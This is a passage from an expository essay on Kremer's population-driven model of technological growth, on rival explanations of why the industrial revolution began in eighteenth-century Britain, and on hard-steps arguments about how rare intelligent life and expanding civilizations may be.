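Real populations can't become infinite, because births take time. In Kremer's fuller model, technology eventually improves faster than the population can grow. Income per person then rises, and at high incomes people have fewer children. Population growth slows while technology continues to advance, roughly as happened in the twentieth century.

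### How well the model fits

Kremer tested the model on estimates of world population going back a million years. He found that population grew by about 0.52% a year for every billion people alive, and this rule accounted for 92% of the variation in growth rates. The table shows when the population would have become infinite under this rule, for several starting dates.

| Starting date | Population | Actual yearly growth afterwards | Date of infinite population |
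|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 million | 0.0045% | About AD 37,700 |
| 4000 BC | 7 million | 0.07% | About AD 23,300 |
| 1000 BC | 50 million | 0.14% | About AD 2800 |
| AD 1 | 170 million | 0.06% | About AD 1120 |
| AD 1000 | 265 million | 0.19% | About AD 1720 |
| AD 1500 | 425 million | 0.25% | About AD 1950 |

Growth did accelerate, as the model predicts. But a forecaster who knew the rule at the end of the ice age would have misdated the explosion by more than 35,000 years, and one in Roman times would have expected it in the Middle Ages. The statistical fit looks good mainly because the largest populations and growth rates are all recent. When Kremer weighted every observation equally, the link between population and growth was not statistically significant in some periods before 1500, partly because of the Mongol conquests and the Black Death. In 1960, three engineers extrapolated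 a similar curve to an infinite population on Friday 13 November 2026, though Kremer presumes they were joking. Growth has instead slowed since the 1960s.

The early population figures are also very uncertain. Kremer's main source gives seven million people in 4000 BC, while other estimates he tested give 86.5 million. With the higher number, his rule would put the explosion at about 1800 BC. Kremer replies that random errors make the link harder to find, because underestimating the population in one period makes the growth that follows look too fast. That is right for random errors, but it doesn't rule out errors that are all in the same direction.

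There are hardly any independent data that could settle this. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) found that Angus Maddison's economic statistics for the period before 1500 rely heavily on the same population atlas Kremer used. The other long series, by Brad DeLong, uses Kremer's population figures directly. Hanson (2000) explains that DeLong filled the gaps in his series by assuming a fixed relation between income and population growth. DeLong's figures therefore can't independently test Kremer's theory.

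Kremer's second test avoids most of these problems. Melting ice flooded several land bridges around 10,000 BC and left groups of people with almost no contact with each other until after 1492. If larger populations invent more, the regions with the most land should have advanced furthest. Kremer set *k* to match the Old World's population density in 1500 and used it to predict the other regions' densities.

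| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | Set to match |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018 to 0.074 | 0.031 |

Technology followed the same order. The Americas had cities and farming. Mainland Australia had hunter-gatherers with boomerangs and spear-throwers, while Tasmanians had neither and had lost the ability to make bone tools. Kremer calculates that the chance of four regions falling into this order at random is 1 in 24.

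The regions differed in much more than size. The Old World also had more kinds of grain and more animals that people could tame, and over half of Australia is desert. The model predicts less than a sixth of the actual population density of the Americas, and it needs a value of *k* about six times higher than the one from world population. Still, the comparison is informative about brains, because people with brains of the same size were thousands of years apart in technology by 1500.

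Population also makes the late arrival of industry much less surprising. By Kremer's estimates, people lived about 590 billion person-years between 300,000 BC and 10,000 BC, and about 715 billion between then and 1750. The second period covers 4% of the time but 55% of the person-years. If every person-year had the same chance of starting an industrial revolution, we should expect it to come late, with nearly a one-in-four chance of it falling between 1000 and 1750. This calculation relies on the same uncertain estimates of early populations, but the conclusion would hold even if they contained large errors.

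### Is a larger population more computation?

A computational explanation could still work if it counted the computation of all human brains together. *Culture, Coal, Colonies, Computation*, a student paper from MIT, similarly proposes that economies diverged because of the distributed computational power of whole societies. At Cotra's rate of 10^15 operations a second per brain, all human brains together performed about 4 × 10^21 operations a second in 10,000 BC and 7 × 10^23 in 1750. That is a 180-fold increase without any growth in individual brains. Food still limited the total, because each additional person had to eat.

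This goes well beyond the original proposal. Branwen and Shulman were explaining why natural selection rarely gives an animal a bigger brain. A population can grow without bigger brains, and farm productivity limits its size. The result is also not evidence about whether intelligence is hard to evolve, since the people concerned already have it.

Total computation isn't a good predictor either. By Cotra's figures, the world's nematodes perform about 10^25 operations a second, over ten times as many as all the people alive in 1750. Human brains produced technology because they could share what they learned. Writing, printing and trade improve that sharing without adding neurons.

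Total population also doesn't explain where industry began. In 1750, China had 225 million people and Europe 140 million. Kremer argues that ideas spread, so a country can benefit from inventions made elsewhere and the most populous one need not lead. He also allows inventiveness to rise with income. Those are reasonable answers, but they mean that population helps explain roughly when industry began in the world as a whole and explains little about Britain. Rewards for inventors may matter more than population size. In one simulated economy, rewards raised the yearly output of new ideas 245-fold between 25,000 BC and the twentieth century, while population raised it 108-fold.

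If we do count population as computation, the gradient looks different from the one inside a single head. In a more general version of Kremer's model, technology improves at the rate

*dA*/*dt* = *g* × *p*^*ψ* × *A*^*φ*

He estimates from modern growth rates and the historical pattern that *ψ* is about 1.2 and *φ* about 0.4. Ten times as many people would then improve technology about 16 times as fast, perhaps because they can specialize and talk to one another. But each time technology doubles, the next improvement of the same percentage takes about 1.5 times as much effort. These estimates depend on strong assumptions, but they show how returns to additional people could be high even if returns to additional neurons were low.

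### Why Britain, and why then

Population and climate leave a range of many centuries. To explain the eighteenth century in particular, historians look at what was unusual about Britain.

The economic historian Robert Allen argues that British workers were expensive by international standards and British coal was very cheap, so a machine that burned coal to save labour was worth inventing in Britain but would have lost money in most other places (his article "Why the Industrial Revolution Was British" is listed as reading in *Econ 210a*, DeLong's 2023 notes for a Berkeley course). Early steam engines wasted so much fuel that they made sense mainly at coal mines, where they pumped out water. Decades of improvement made them efficient enough for countries where coal was more expensive, and industry spread.

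Coal mattered because it meant people's energy supply was no longer limited by what land could grow. Without it, Britain would have needed enormous forests for fuel. *Culture, Coal, Colonies, Computation* cites the historian E. A. Wrigley's estimate that a miner supplied about 130 times as much energy a year as a farm worker.

Joel Mokyr gives more credit to knowledge. He argues that by the eighteenth century, educated Europeans had come to believe that science should be useful. They wrote to one another across borders, published what they found and worked with skilled craftsmen who could turn a principle into a machine. In *Culture and the Great Escape*, Voth contrasts this view with a darker one in which factory discipline, clocks and mass schooling forced people into industrial habits.

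Allen and Mokyr disagree about what was scarce. Allen thinks it was a reason to invent, and that the same British scientists and craftsmen would have built few engines if wages had been low and coal expensive. Mokyr thinks it was the ability to invent and to keep inventing. China had burned coal for centuries without building a steam engine, and earlier bursts of growth had faded because people didn't understand why their techniques worked. Allen's evidence is also disputed, since later research suggests that women who spun thread by hand earned much less than he assumed. Lower wages would weaken the incentive to mechanize spinning.

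The two accounts overlap, because Allen accepts that the first steam engines depended on the scientific discovery that air has weight. We can't rerun history without the coal or the scientists, so we may never know how much each contributed. But both accounts rely on changes in human circumstances, such as wages, mines and scientific societies, rather than in the human brain. These circumstances can change within a century or two, which is fast enough to help explain why the industrial revolution began in the eighteenth century.

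### Was industry itself a hard step?

An unlikely combination of wages, coal and science might suggest that industry was one more hard step. The interval formula derived earlier gives a simple test. With six hard steps in a window of five billion years, the chance that a chosen interval is 300,000 years or less is

1 − (1 − 300,000 / 5,000,000,000)⁶ ≈ 0.04%

Industry came far too quickly to be an ordinary hard step in the history of the planet.

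This test assumes that humans would have had billions of years to industrialize, but mammal species usually last only about a million years. If ours would have died out after a million years without industry, then even an unlikely industrial revolution, if it happened at all, would have a 30% chance of happening in the first 300,000 years, so its timing is unremarkable.

Dividing the interval into stages gives better evidence. Farming began independently many times, and the peoples of the Old World and the Americas separately developed cities, states, writing and calendars. None of these can have been very improbable for humans in a warm, steady climate, so any hard step must lie between the first cities and the first factories, which were about 5,000 years apart. By some estimates the next ice age is around 50,000 years away. If city life could have continued until then, a hard step would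 have been completed this early about 9% of the time, which is modest evidence that there wasn't one.

Industry has only one known origin, which would normally count in favour of a hard step. Here it is very weak evidence, because industry spread so fast. Farming advanced across Europe at about a kilometre a year, which left distant regions thousands of years to invent it for themselves. Railways and factories had reached every inhabited continent within about 150 years. Suppose that six regions would all have industrialized on their own, at random dates spread over 7,000 years, much like the origins of farming. The chance that the second would start more than 150 years after the first is

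(1 − 150/7,000)⁶ ≈ 88%

so even if industry were inevitable everywhere, we would probably see it begin only once. Whether other regions were heading that way is disputed. *Culture, Coal, Colonies, Computation* describes research in which parts of Asia had living standards comparable to Europe's, and in which Japan and its neighbours followed a separate path that used more labour and less capital.

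### The case for six hard steps

Naudé (2026), in *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, a discussion paper from the labour-economics network IZA@LISER, applies Carter's model to industry directly. Naudé argues that the industrial revolution needed at least six hard steps:

1. a population large enough to produce many ideas
2. people with enough knowledge and skill to improve them
3. a shift towards smaller families with better-educated children
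4. institutions that encouraged investment, such as property rights
5. a culture that applied science to technology
6. plentiful, affordable energy

Naudé dates the completion of the last step to about 1700. He looked for the level of world output above which the figures best fit a *power law*, a pattern in which a few values are far larger than the rest, and found that it was the output of 1700. This calculation doesn't use the number of steps, although the paper's abstract presents the date as following from the assumption that there were six. The date is also less precise than it looks, because the early output estimates he lists are a century or more apart. As independent support, he cites Cambridge research on occupations in England and Wales, which found that the main shift from farming to manufacturing took place between 1600 and 1700.

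Naudé then tried to estimate the number of steps from the data. In Carter's model, the chance of finishing *n* hard steps by time *t* rises as *t*ⁿ, so he fitted world output between AD 1 and 1700 to a power of time. The best exponent was 0.6, which he acknowledges is far from six. He kept six and, noting that historians had guessed most of the early figures, replaced them with a curve whose exponent he set to six. His new estimate for 1600 is $681 billion, compared with $778 billion in the original series. The early data are poor, but the new figures can't be evidence for six steps, because they assume it.

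Even perfect data wouldn't help, because Carter's formula gives the probability that a series of events has finished, and the size of an economy isn't a probability. The exponent also depends on the date from which time is measured. Naudé uses AD 1, which has no significance for economic growth. If time were measured from the origin of *Homo sapiens* 300,000 years ago, the rise in output between AD 1 and 1700 would imply an exponent of about 220, which is an implausible number of hard steps.

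Most of the six items don't behave like hard steps either, and Naudé doesn't estimate waiting times for any of them. Population and knowledge grew gradually, each adding to the other's growth, as in Kremer's model. The shift to smaller families came in the nineteenth century in most of Europe, so it can't have been a condition for an industrial revolution that began in 1700.

Carter's own mathematics provides a stronger objection, because it implies that six hard steps occurring over the 300,000 years of human history should be scattered through it. Naudé's six all date from the period since farming began, and several from the seventeenth century or later. Given that the last came at the end, the chance that the other five would all fall within the final 10,000 years is (1/30)⁵, or about one in 24 million. Conditions that appear together so late are much more likely to have caused one another,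 or to share a cause such as a growing population, than to have arisen independently by luck.

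## Would expensive computation make intelligence rare?

Carter contrasts two extreme views, that intelligence is very rare even where conditions favour it and that it arises wherever it can. Slow evolution towards intelligence is compatible with the second view, however late intelligence appears. Simpson (2016), in *The longevity of habitable planets and the development of intelligent life*, calls the development of intelligent life "slow but almost inevitable". He explains its late arrival on Earth by proposing that many planets are habitable only briefly.

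Expensive computation could slow the evolution of intelligence without making it rare. Intelligence could be rare if it usually took longer to evolve than planets stay habitable, if ecosystems seldom supplied enough energy for large brains, or if the demands of computation created a barrier that lineages crossed only by luck.

### When the climb outlasts the window

Suppose that habitable windows vary at random around an average of *W* = 3 billion years, with short ones more common than long ones. If their lengths follow an exponential distribution, the share of planets that stay habitable for longer than *t* is

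e^(−*t*/*W*)

A climb of 4.5 billion years then succeeds on e^(−1.5), or about 22%, of planets. A climb of 45 billion years succeeds on e^(−15), or about 3 in 10 million, of planets. So a slow climb can make intelligence rare, but only if it takes much longer than a typical window.

Brain evolution took up little of Earth's 4.5 billion years. The table shows how much it would matter if intelligence needed more computation, using the earlier illustration in which neuron numbers double every 30 million years.

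| Change | Extra time | Fall in the number of planets that finish |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence needs ten times as many neurons | 100 million years | 3% |
| Brains grow half as fast | 590 million years | 18% |
| Brains double about once every billion years | 21 billion years | 99.9% |

Earth's history makes the last row hard to believe. A reliable climb should take about the same time on similar planets, and Earth's took no more than 4.5 billion years. If a climb consisted of 100 equal steps and took 45 billion years on average, only about one planet in 10^62 would finish within 4.5 billion years. Treating Earth as such an exception would mean relying on luck again.

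Short windows of habitability are more plausible. Under an exponential distribution, a planet that has just finished the climb stays habitable for another *W* years on average, whatever its age. Earth has about a billion years left, which suggests that *W* may be nearer to one billion than three. If *W* is one billion years, only 1.1% of planets would stay habitable long enough to complete a 4.5-billion-year climb. *Multiverse Predictions for Habitability* (2019) discusses a similar "easy stroll" model, in which intelligence develops reliably but few planets stay habitable for long. In that case intelligence would be uncommon mainly because of geology and climate, and neurons that used less energy would do little to make it more common.

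### What the Sun suggests

If intelligence took 45 billion years to evolve, observers could not arise around the Sun, which will burn steadily for only about 10 billion years. Only stars with less than about 60% of the Sun's mass last long enough, and most of those are red dwarfs. No observers could have evolved yet even around those stars, because the universe is only 13.8 billion years old.

Red dwarfs also matter for less extreme cases. *Formulation and Resolutions of the Red Sky Paradox* (Kipping, 2021) estimates that they are about five times as common as Sun-like stars and last about 20 times as long on average. If intelligence depends on a rare chance event, only about one civilization in 100 should be near a Sun-like star. If intelligence almost always appears in the time available, the extra time makes no difference, and the figure is one in six.

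The one-in-six figure applies to a slow climb that fits inside most habitable windows, because a planet that reliably completes the climb in 4.5 billion years gains nothing from staying habitable for trillions. The fact that we orbit a yellow star therefore favours a slow climb over a single hard step by about 17 to 1, provided that red dwarf planets are as habitable as Earth.

Planets around red dwarfs may well be less suitable for intelligent life than those around Sun-like stars. Young red dwarfs stay unusually bright for up to a few billion years, which could ruin planets that would later have been at the right distance for life. This could explain why we orbit a Sun-like star rather than a red dwarf. Kipping calculates that the puzzle disappears if intelligence arises at least 100 times more slowly around red dwarfs, or if their planets stay suitable for less than a fifth as long as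 those of Sun-like stars. Either would also remove the evidence that intelligence evolves slowly.

Researchers disagree about how surprising it is that we orbit a yellow star. Haqq-Misra, Kopparapu and Wolf (2017), in *Why do we find ourselves around a yellow star*, consider it only a slight statistical anomaly. Kipping objects that they make the chance of intelligence proportional to a star's lifetime, which would turn a 5% chance into an impossible 500% for a star that lasts 100 times as long.

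In a later paper, *Solar Hegemony*, Kipping (2025) simulated a million stars and tested how well several hypotheses explain both the Sun's mass and humanity's early place in cosmic history. The hypothesis that small stars never host observers explained the two facts about 1,600 times better than luck. The hypothesis that habitable windows are short did about 33 times worse than the small-star hypothesis, because it explains our early arrival but not the Sun's mass. Even on his most cautious assumptions, Kipping rules out observers around stars below about a third of the Sun's mass at 95% confidence.

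Kipping warns that the factor of 1,600 is not the final odds, because people may reasonably start by thinking some hypotheses likelier than others. His simulation also counts a star as a possible home for new observers for as long as it stays habitable. But if intelligence evolved reliably, most planets would produce their first civilization at a similar age, and we would need to attribute much less to luck.

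### Too little food, or too little luck

A planet whose ecosystems can't feed large-brained animals will never evolve intelligence like ours, however long it lasts. Because of the selection effect, we can't tell directly from Earth how common such planets are, but Earth's surplus of food is a better clue. If rich ecosystems were very rare, and richer ones rarer still, most observers should find that their planet can barely support a large brain. On Earth, a five-tonne elephant could power a human brain with just over 1% of its energy. That suggests Earth is well above the minimum, although one animal's energy use is a crude measure of an ecosystem.

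A barrier that depends on luck can make intelligence far rarer. The three-mutation fitness valley described earlier takes two trillion years to cross on average, so only about one planet in 2,000 would cross it in a billion years. (A brain design that is hard to find would have the same effect even if its neurons used no energy.)

Disasters can turn even a reliable climb into a matter of luck. Suppose that brains need 600 million uninterrupted years to reach human level, and that a disaster sends them back to the start every *M* years on average. The average wait for a clear run of length *D* is

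*M* × (e^(*D*/*M*) − 1)

| Average time between disasters | Average wait for 600 million clear years |
|---|---|
| 600 million years | 1 billion years |
| 300 million years | 1.9 billion years |
| 200 million years | 3.8 billion years |
| 100 million years | 40 billion years |

If disasters come every 100 million years on average, doubling the climb from 600 million to 1.2 billion years raises the average wait from 40 billion years to 16 trillion. Expensive computation could then make intelligence rare just by slowing the evolution of larger brains.

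Most planets where intelligence evolved in this way would have fossils of earlier progress that was lost. If animals have 1.6 billion years in all and disasters come every 100 million years, about ten in eleven of these planets would have lost partial progress at least once. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall point out that Earth's fossils show no such cycle of growing brains and catastrophic setbacks.

Their own model gives a planet six hard steps, each with an average wait 1,000 times the planet's lifetime, and makes later advances increasingly vulnerable to disasters that undo them. On planets that completed all six, the steps came progressively closer together. The burst of complexity in Earth's last 500 million years could therefore contain several hard steps, even though such close spacing is usually taken as evidence against that. A lack of failed attempts is weaker evidence against this version,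 because hard steps succeed so rarely that there is seldom an earlier success to lose.

Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall also tested whether disasters could delay intelligence without any hard steps. In their model, each of five steps takes about a tenth of the planet's lifetime, so 97% of planets would complete them all if there were no disasters. Bursts of radiation, common when the galaxy was young, delay life on land until the bursts become rarer. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall reject this explanation because such bursts should have had little effect in deep water, where complex cells still took over a billion years to appear. The explanation also implies that some civilizations should be hundreds of millions of years older than ours.

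### Odds of three to two

Kipping (2020), in *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival*, asked whether intelligence would usually appear if Earth's history ran again. He treated the origin of life and the later evolution of intelligence as two chance events, each with a constant but unknown rate, in a window of 5.3 billion years. The first traces of life appear 0.9 billion years into the window, or 0.3 billion if disputed carbon deposits count, and humans arrived after 4.4 billion.

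Spiegel and Turner (2011) had found, in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*, that conclusions about the origin of life depended mostly on the prior. Kipping therefore chose priors that favour neither success nor failure. He compared a very low rate for intelligence with the average over all possible rates. The dates were 1.4 to 1.6 times as likely under the low rate, which gives odds of about 3 to 2 that intelligence would rarely evolve again.

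Those odds would move someone from 50% to 60%. A simplified calculation with a single step shows why the evidence is so weak. If intelligence takes 5.3 billion years on average, 63% of planets with a window as long as Earth's will produce it. Yet this hypothesis predicts our arrival date 69% as well as one in which almost no planets produce intelligence. Only hypotheses with much shorter average waits predict the date badly.

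Kipping's model also leaves out gradual progress toward intelligence, because it assumes that intelligence is equally likely to appear in any year. If a reliable process took four billion years to produce intelligence, a late date would be very likely, and intelligence would appear in nearly every rerun of Earth's history.

Kipping's later paper, *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs* (2025), updates the odds for life but not for intelligence. It uses a new estimate that the last common ancestor of all living things existed 4.2 billion years ago. If that date is correct, the odds that life starts quickly on planets like Earth rise to about 13 to 1. An earlier origin of life also means that intelligence took longer to appear, so the new date gives no reason to think that intelligence comes quickly.

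### Would life elsewhere take the same route?

In Inference, the astrophysicist Charles Lineweaver objects to using Earth's major transitions to predict what happens on other planets. He compares them to puzzles that a researcher gives to a crow. The time the crow takes to solve each puzzle shows how hard it is for crows, but can't be used to make predictions about a planet without crows. Complex cells, sexual reproduction and human-like intelligence all arose on our own branch of the tree of life, and hundreds of other lineages did not evolve them. Lineweaver thinks predicting when they will arise elsewhere makes as little sense as predicting when the Great Vowel Shift, a change in English pronunciation, will happen on another planet.

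He doesn't think the repeated evolution of traits such as eyes and wings solves the problem. These traits all arose in organisms with complex cells, which inherited much of the necessary equipment from a common ancestor.

Hanson replied in a letter to Inference (2022) with two arguments. In the first, he supposed that planets differ in their chance, *R*, of producing life at our technological level. Planets with a higher *R* succeed more often, and Earth is probably typical of those that succeed. If the logarithm of *R* follows a bell curve with standard deviation *σ*, the median chance among successful planets is e^(*σ*²) times the median among all planets, or about 55 times with *σ* = 2. Earth's chance is therefore some evidence about other planets' chances, but it mainly suggests an upper limit on them.

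His other argument uses the lack of visible civilizations among the galaxy's 200 billion or so stars. He assumed that a civilization like ours has at least a one-in-a-million chance of becoming permanently visible across the galaxy within ten million years. If the expected number of visible civilizations is below 1,000, fewer than one star in 200 can have had a planet that reached our level. But 1,000 is far too generous, because even if the expected number were seven, the chance of seeing none would be only about one in 1,000. Using seven lowers the limit to about one star in 29,000.

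Lineweaver answered that "advanced life" isn't a real group. He argued that if it included beings on other planets, it should also include chimpanzees, which are much more closely related to us. He added that no human-like species evolved on continents that human ancestors had not reached.

Hanson defines the group by what its members can do, so kinship seems the wrong test. Crows and apes are only distantly related, yet both use tools. Lineweaver's objection to the individual steps is stronger, since nobody knows whether intelligence requires anything like our complex cells. But if planets like Earth offered a much easier route, another lineage would probably have taken it here before us. His objection therefore matters most for planets unlike Earth. Energy should matter on every route because all computation uses some, though the pigeon measurements show how much the amount can vary.

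### From hard steps to a density of civilizations

Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, use the number of hard steps to estimate how far apart civilizations are. Their model concerns "grabby" civilizations, which expand quickly, last a long time and visibly change the regions they occupy. It has three parameters:

- *The power, n.* The chance that a grabby civilization has started in a region by time *t* rises as (*t*/*k*)ⁿ. The estimate of *n* comes from the number of hard steps in Earth's history, and their middle value is six.
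- *The timescale, k.* They set this by assuming that today is a typical date for such a civilization to begin.
- *The speed of expansion.* If grabby civilizations spread slowly, their enormous territories should be visible in our sky. We see none, so they probably spread at more than half the speed of light and would reach us soon after we first saw them.

These numbers give a rough estimate of the density of civilizations. With *n* = 6, starting dates are spread over about a sixth of the universe's age, or 2.3 billion years. At half the speed of light, a civilization covers 1.15 billion light-years in that time. A cube that wide contains about three million galaxies. One civilization per cube is close to the full model's estimate of roughly one per million galaxies. Doubling *n* halves the spread of dates and therefore the distance covered, so about eight times as many civilizations can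 start before their neighbours arrive.

Hanson and colleagues proposed the model to explain why humans appeared so early. They calculate that more than 99% of advanced life should appear after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years. Grabby civilizations would set a deadline by filling the universe before most of that life could evolve. In Kipping's 2025 simulation, a simple deadline of this kind fitted the evidence about 70 times worse than the hypothesis that small stars have no observers, because it doesn't explain why we orbit the Sun. Hanson and colleagues reply in effect that ruling out small stars assumes life must follow a path like Earth's, when it might also thrive on ocean worlds.

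If some of Earth's history was a slow climb, less time was available for hard steps. Hanson and colleagues take Earth's window as 5.4 billion years, with 1.1 billion remaining. If slow climbs and other delays took *E* billion years and there were *e* hard steps, (5.4 − *E*)/(*e* + 1) billion years should be left at the end of the window.

| Time spent on slow climbs and other delays | Hard steps implied by the time remaining |
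|---|---|
| None | 3.9 |
| 0.6 billion years, roughly the history of brains | 3.4 |
| 2 billion years | 2.1 |
| 3.2 billion years | 1 |
| 4.3 billion years | 0 |

Their middle value is higher because life's early start suggests more steps. A slow climb in brains alone would therefore change the estimate only a little. If *n* fell in proportion, grabby civilizations would be about a third less common, by the rough calculation above. Two billion years of delays would make them about 85% less common.

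In the model, fewer hard steps mean fewer civilizations, because the model has to match both when we appeared and the fact that we see no other civilizations. With fewer steps, civilizations' starting dates are more spread out, so the earliest ones have longer to expand. They must then be farther apart, or one of them would probably have reached us already.

If there are no hard steps, this calculation does not apply. Civilizations would begin when their planets reached the right age, and many planets should have reached it before Earth did. Lineweaver reports that two-thirds of known Earth-like planets are older than ours, by an average of two billion years.

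### What an empty sky can add

A civilization spreading at 1% of the speed of light would cross the Milky Way in about ten million years. If even a few planets older than Earth had produced technological civilizations two billion years before Earth did, one of those civilizations could have settled the galaxy many times over. We see no sign of this, which is evidence that few planets produce such civilizations, or that few civilizations spread visibly.

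The lack of visible civilizations doesn't show whether few reach our level or few become visible afterwards. The expected number of visible civilizations is the number of stars multiplied by the chance that a star produces a civilization at our level and the chance that such a civilization then becomes visible. The galaxy would look equally empty if one star in 29 billion produced a civilization and all of them expanded, or if one star in 100 produced one but only about three civilizations in a billion expanded.

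Recent papers place the obstacle to detectable civilizations at different stages. *Constraining the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilization in the Galaxy* (2026) assumes that technological life arises on every Earth-like planet, and uses the lack of detections to estimate a limit on how long civilizations last. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machines could spread through space without becoming conspicuous, so the lack of detections rules out only a high density of conspicuous civilizations.

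The grabby model quantifies this trade-off. With *n* = 6, we should expect even one other civilization to have existed in our galaxy only if there are more than 10,000 quiet civilizations for every grabby one. We should expect one to be active now only if the ratio exceeds ten million, assuming each lasts a million years. Someone who thinks humanity is typical and has a 1% chance of becoming grabby should therefore expect us to be the first civilization in the Milky Way.

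That still leaves open whether the main obstacle is life, complex cells, brains or culture. If 99.9% of living planets fail at one of these stages, we would observe the same thing whichever stage it is. Spiegel and Turner note that finding even one independent origin of life would be strong evidence that life is not extremely rare. If we made such a discovery and still found no signs of intelligence elsewhere, it would become more likely that the obstacle is a later stage, such as the evolution of large brains.
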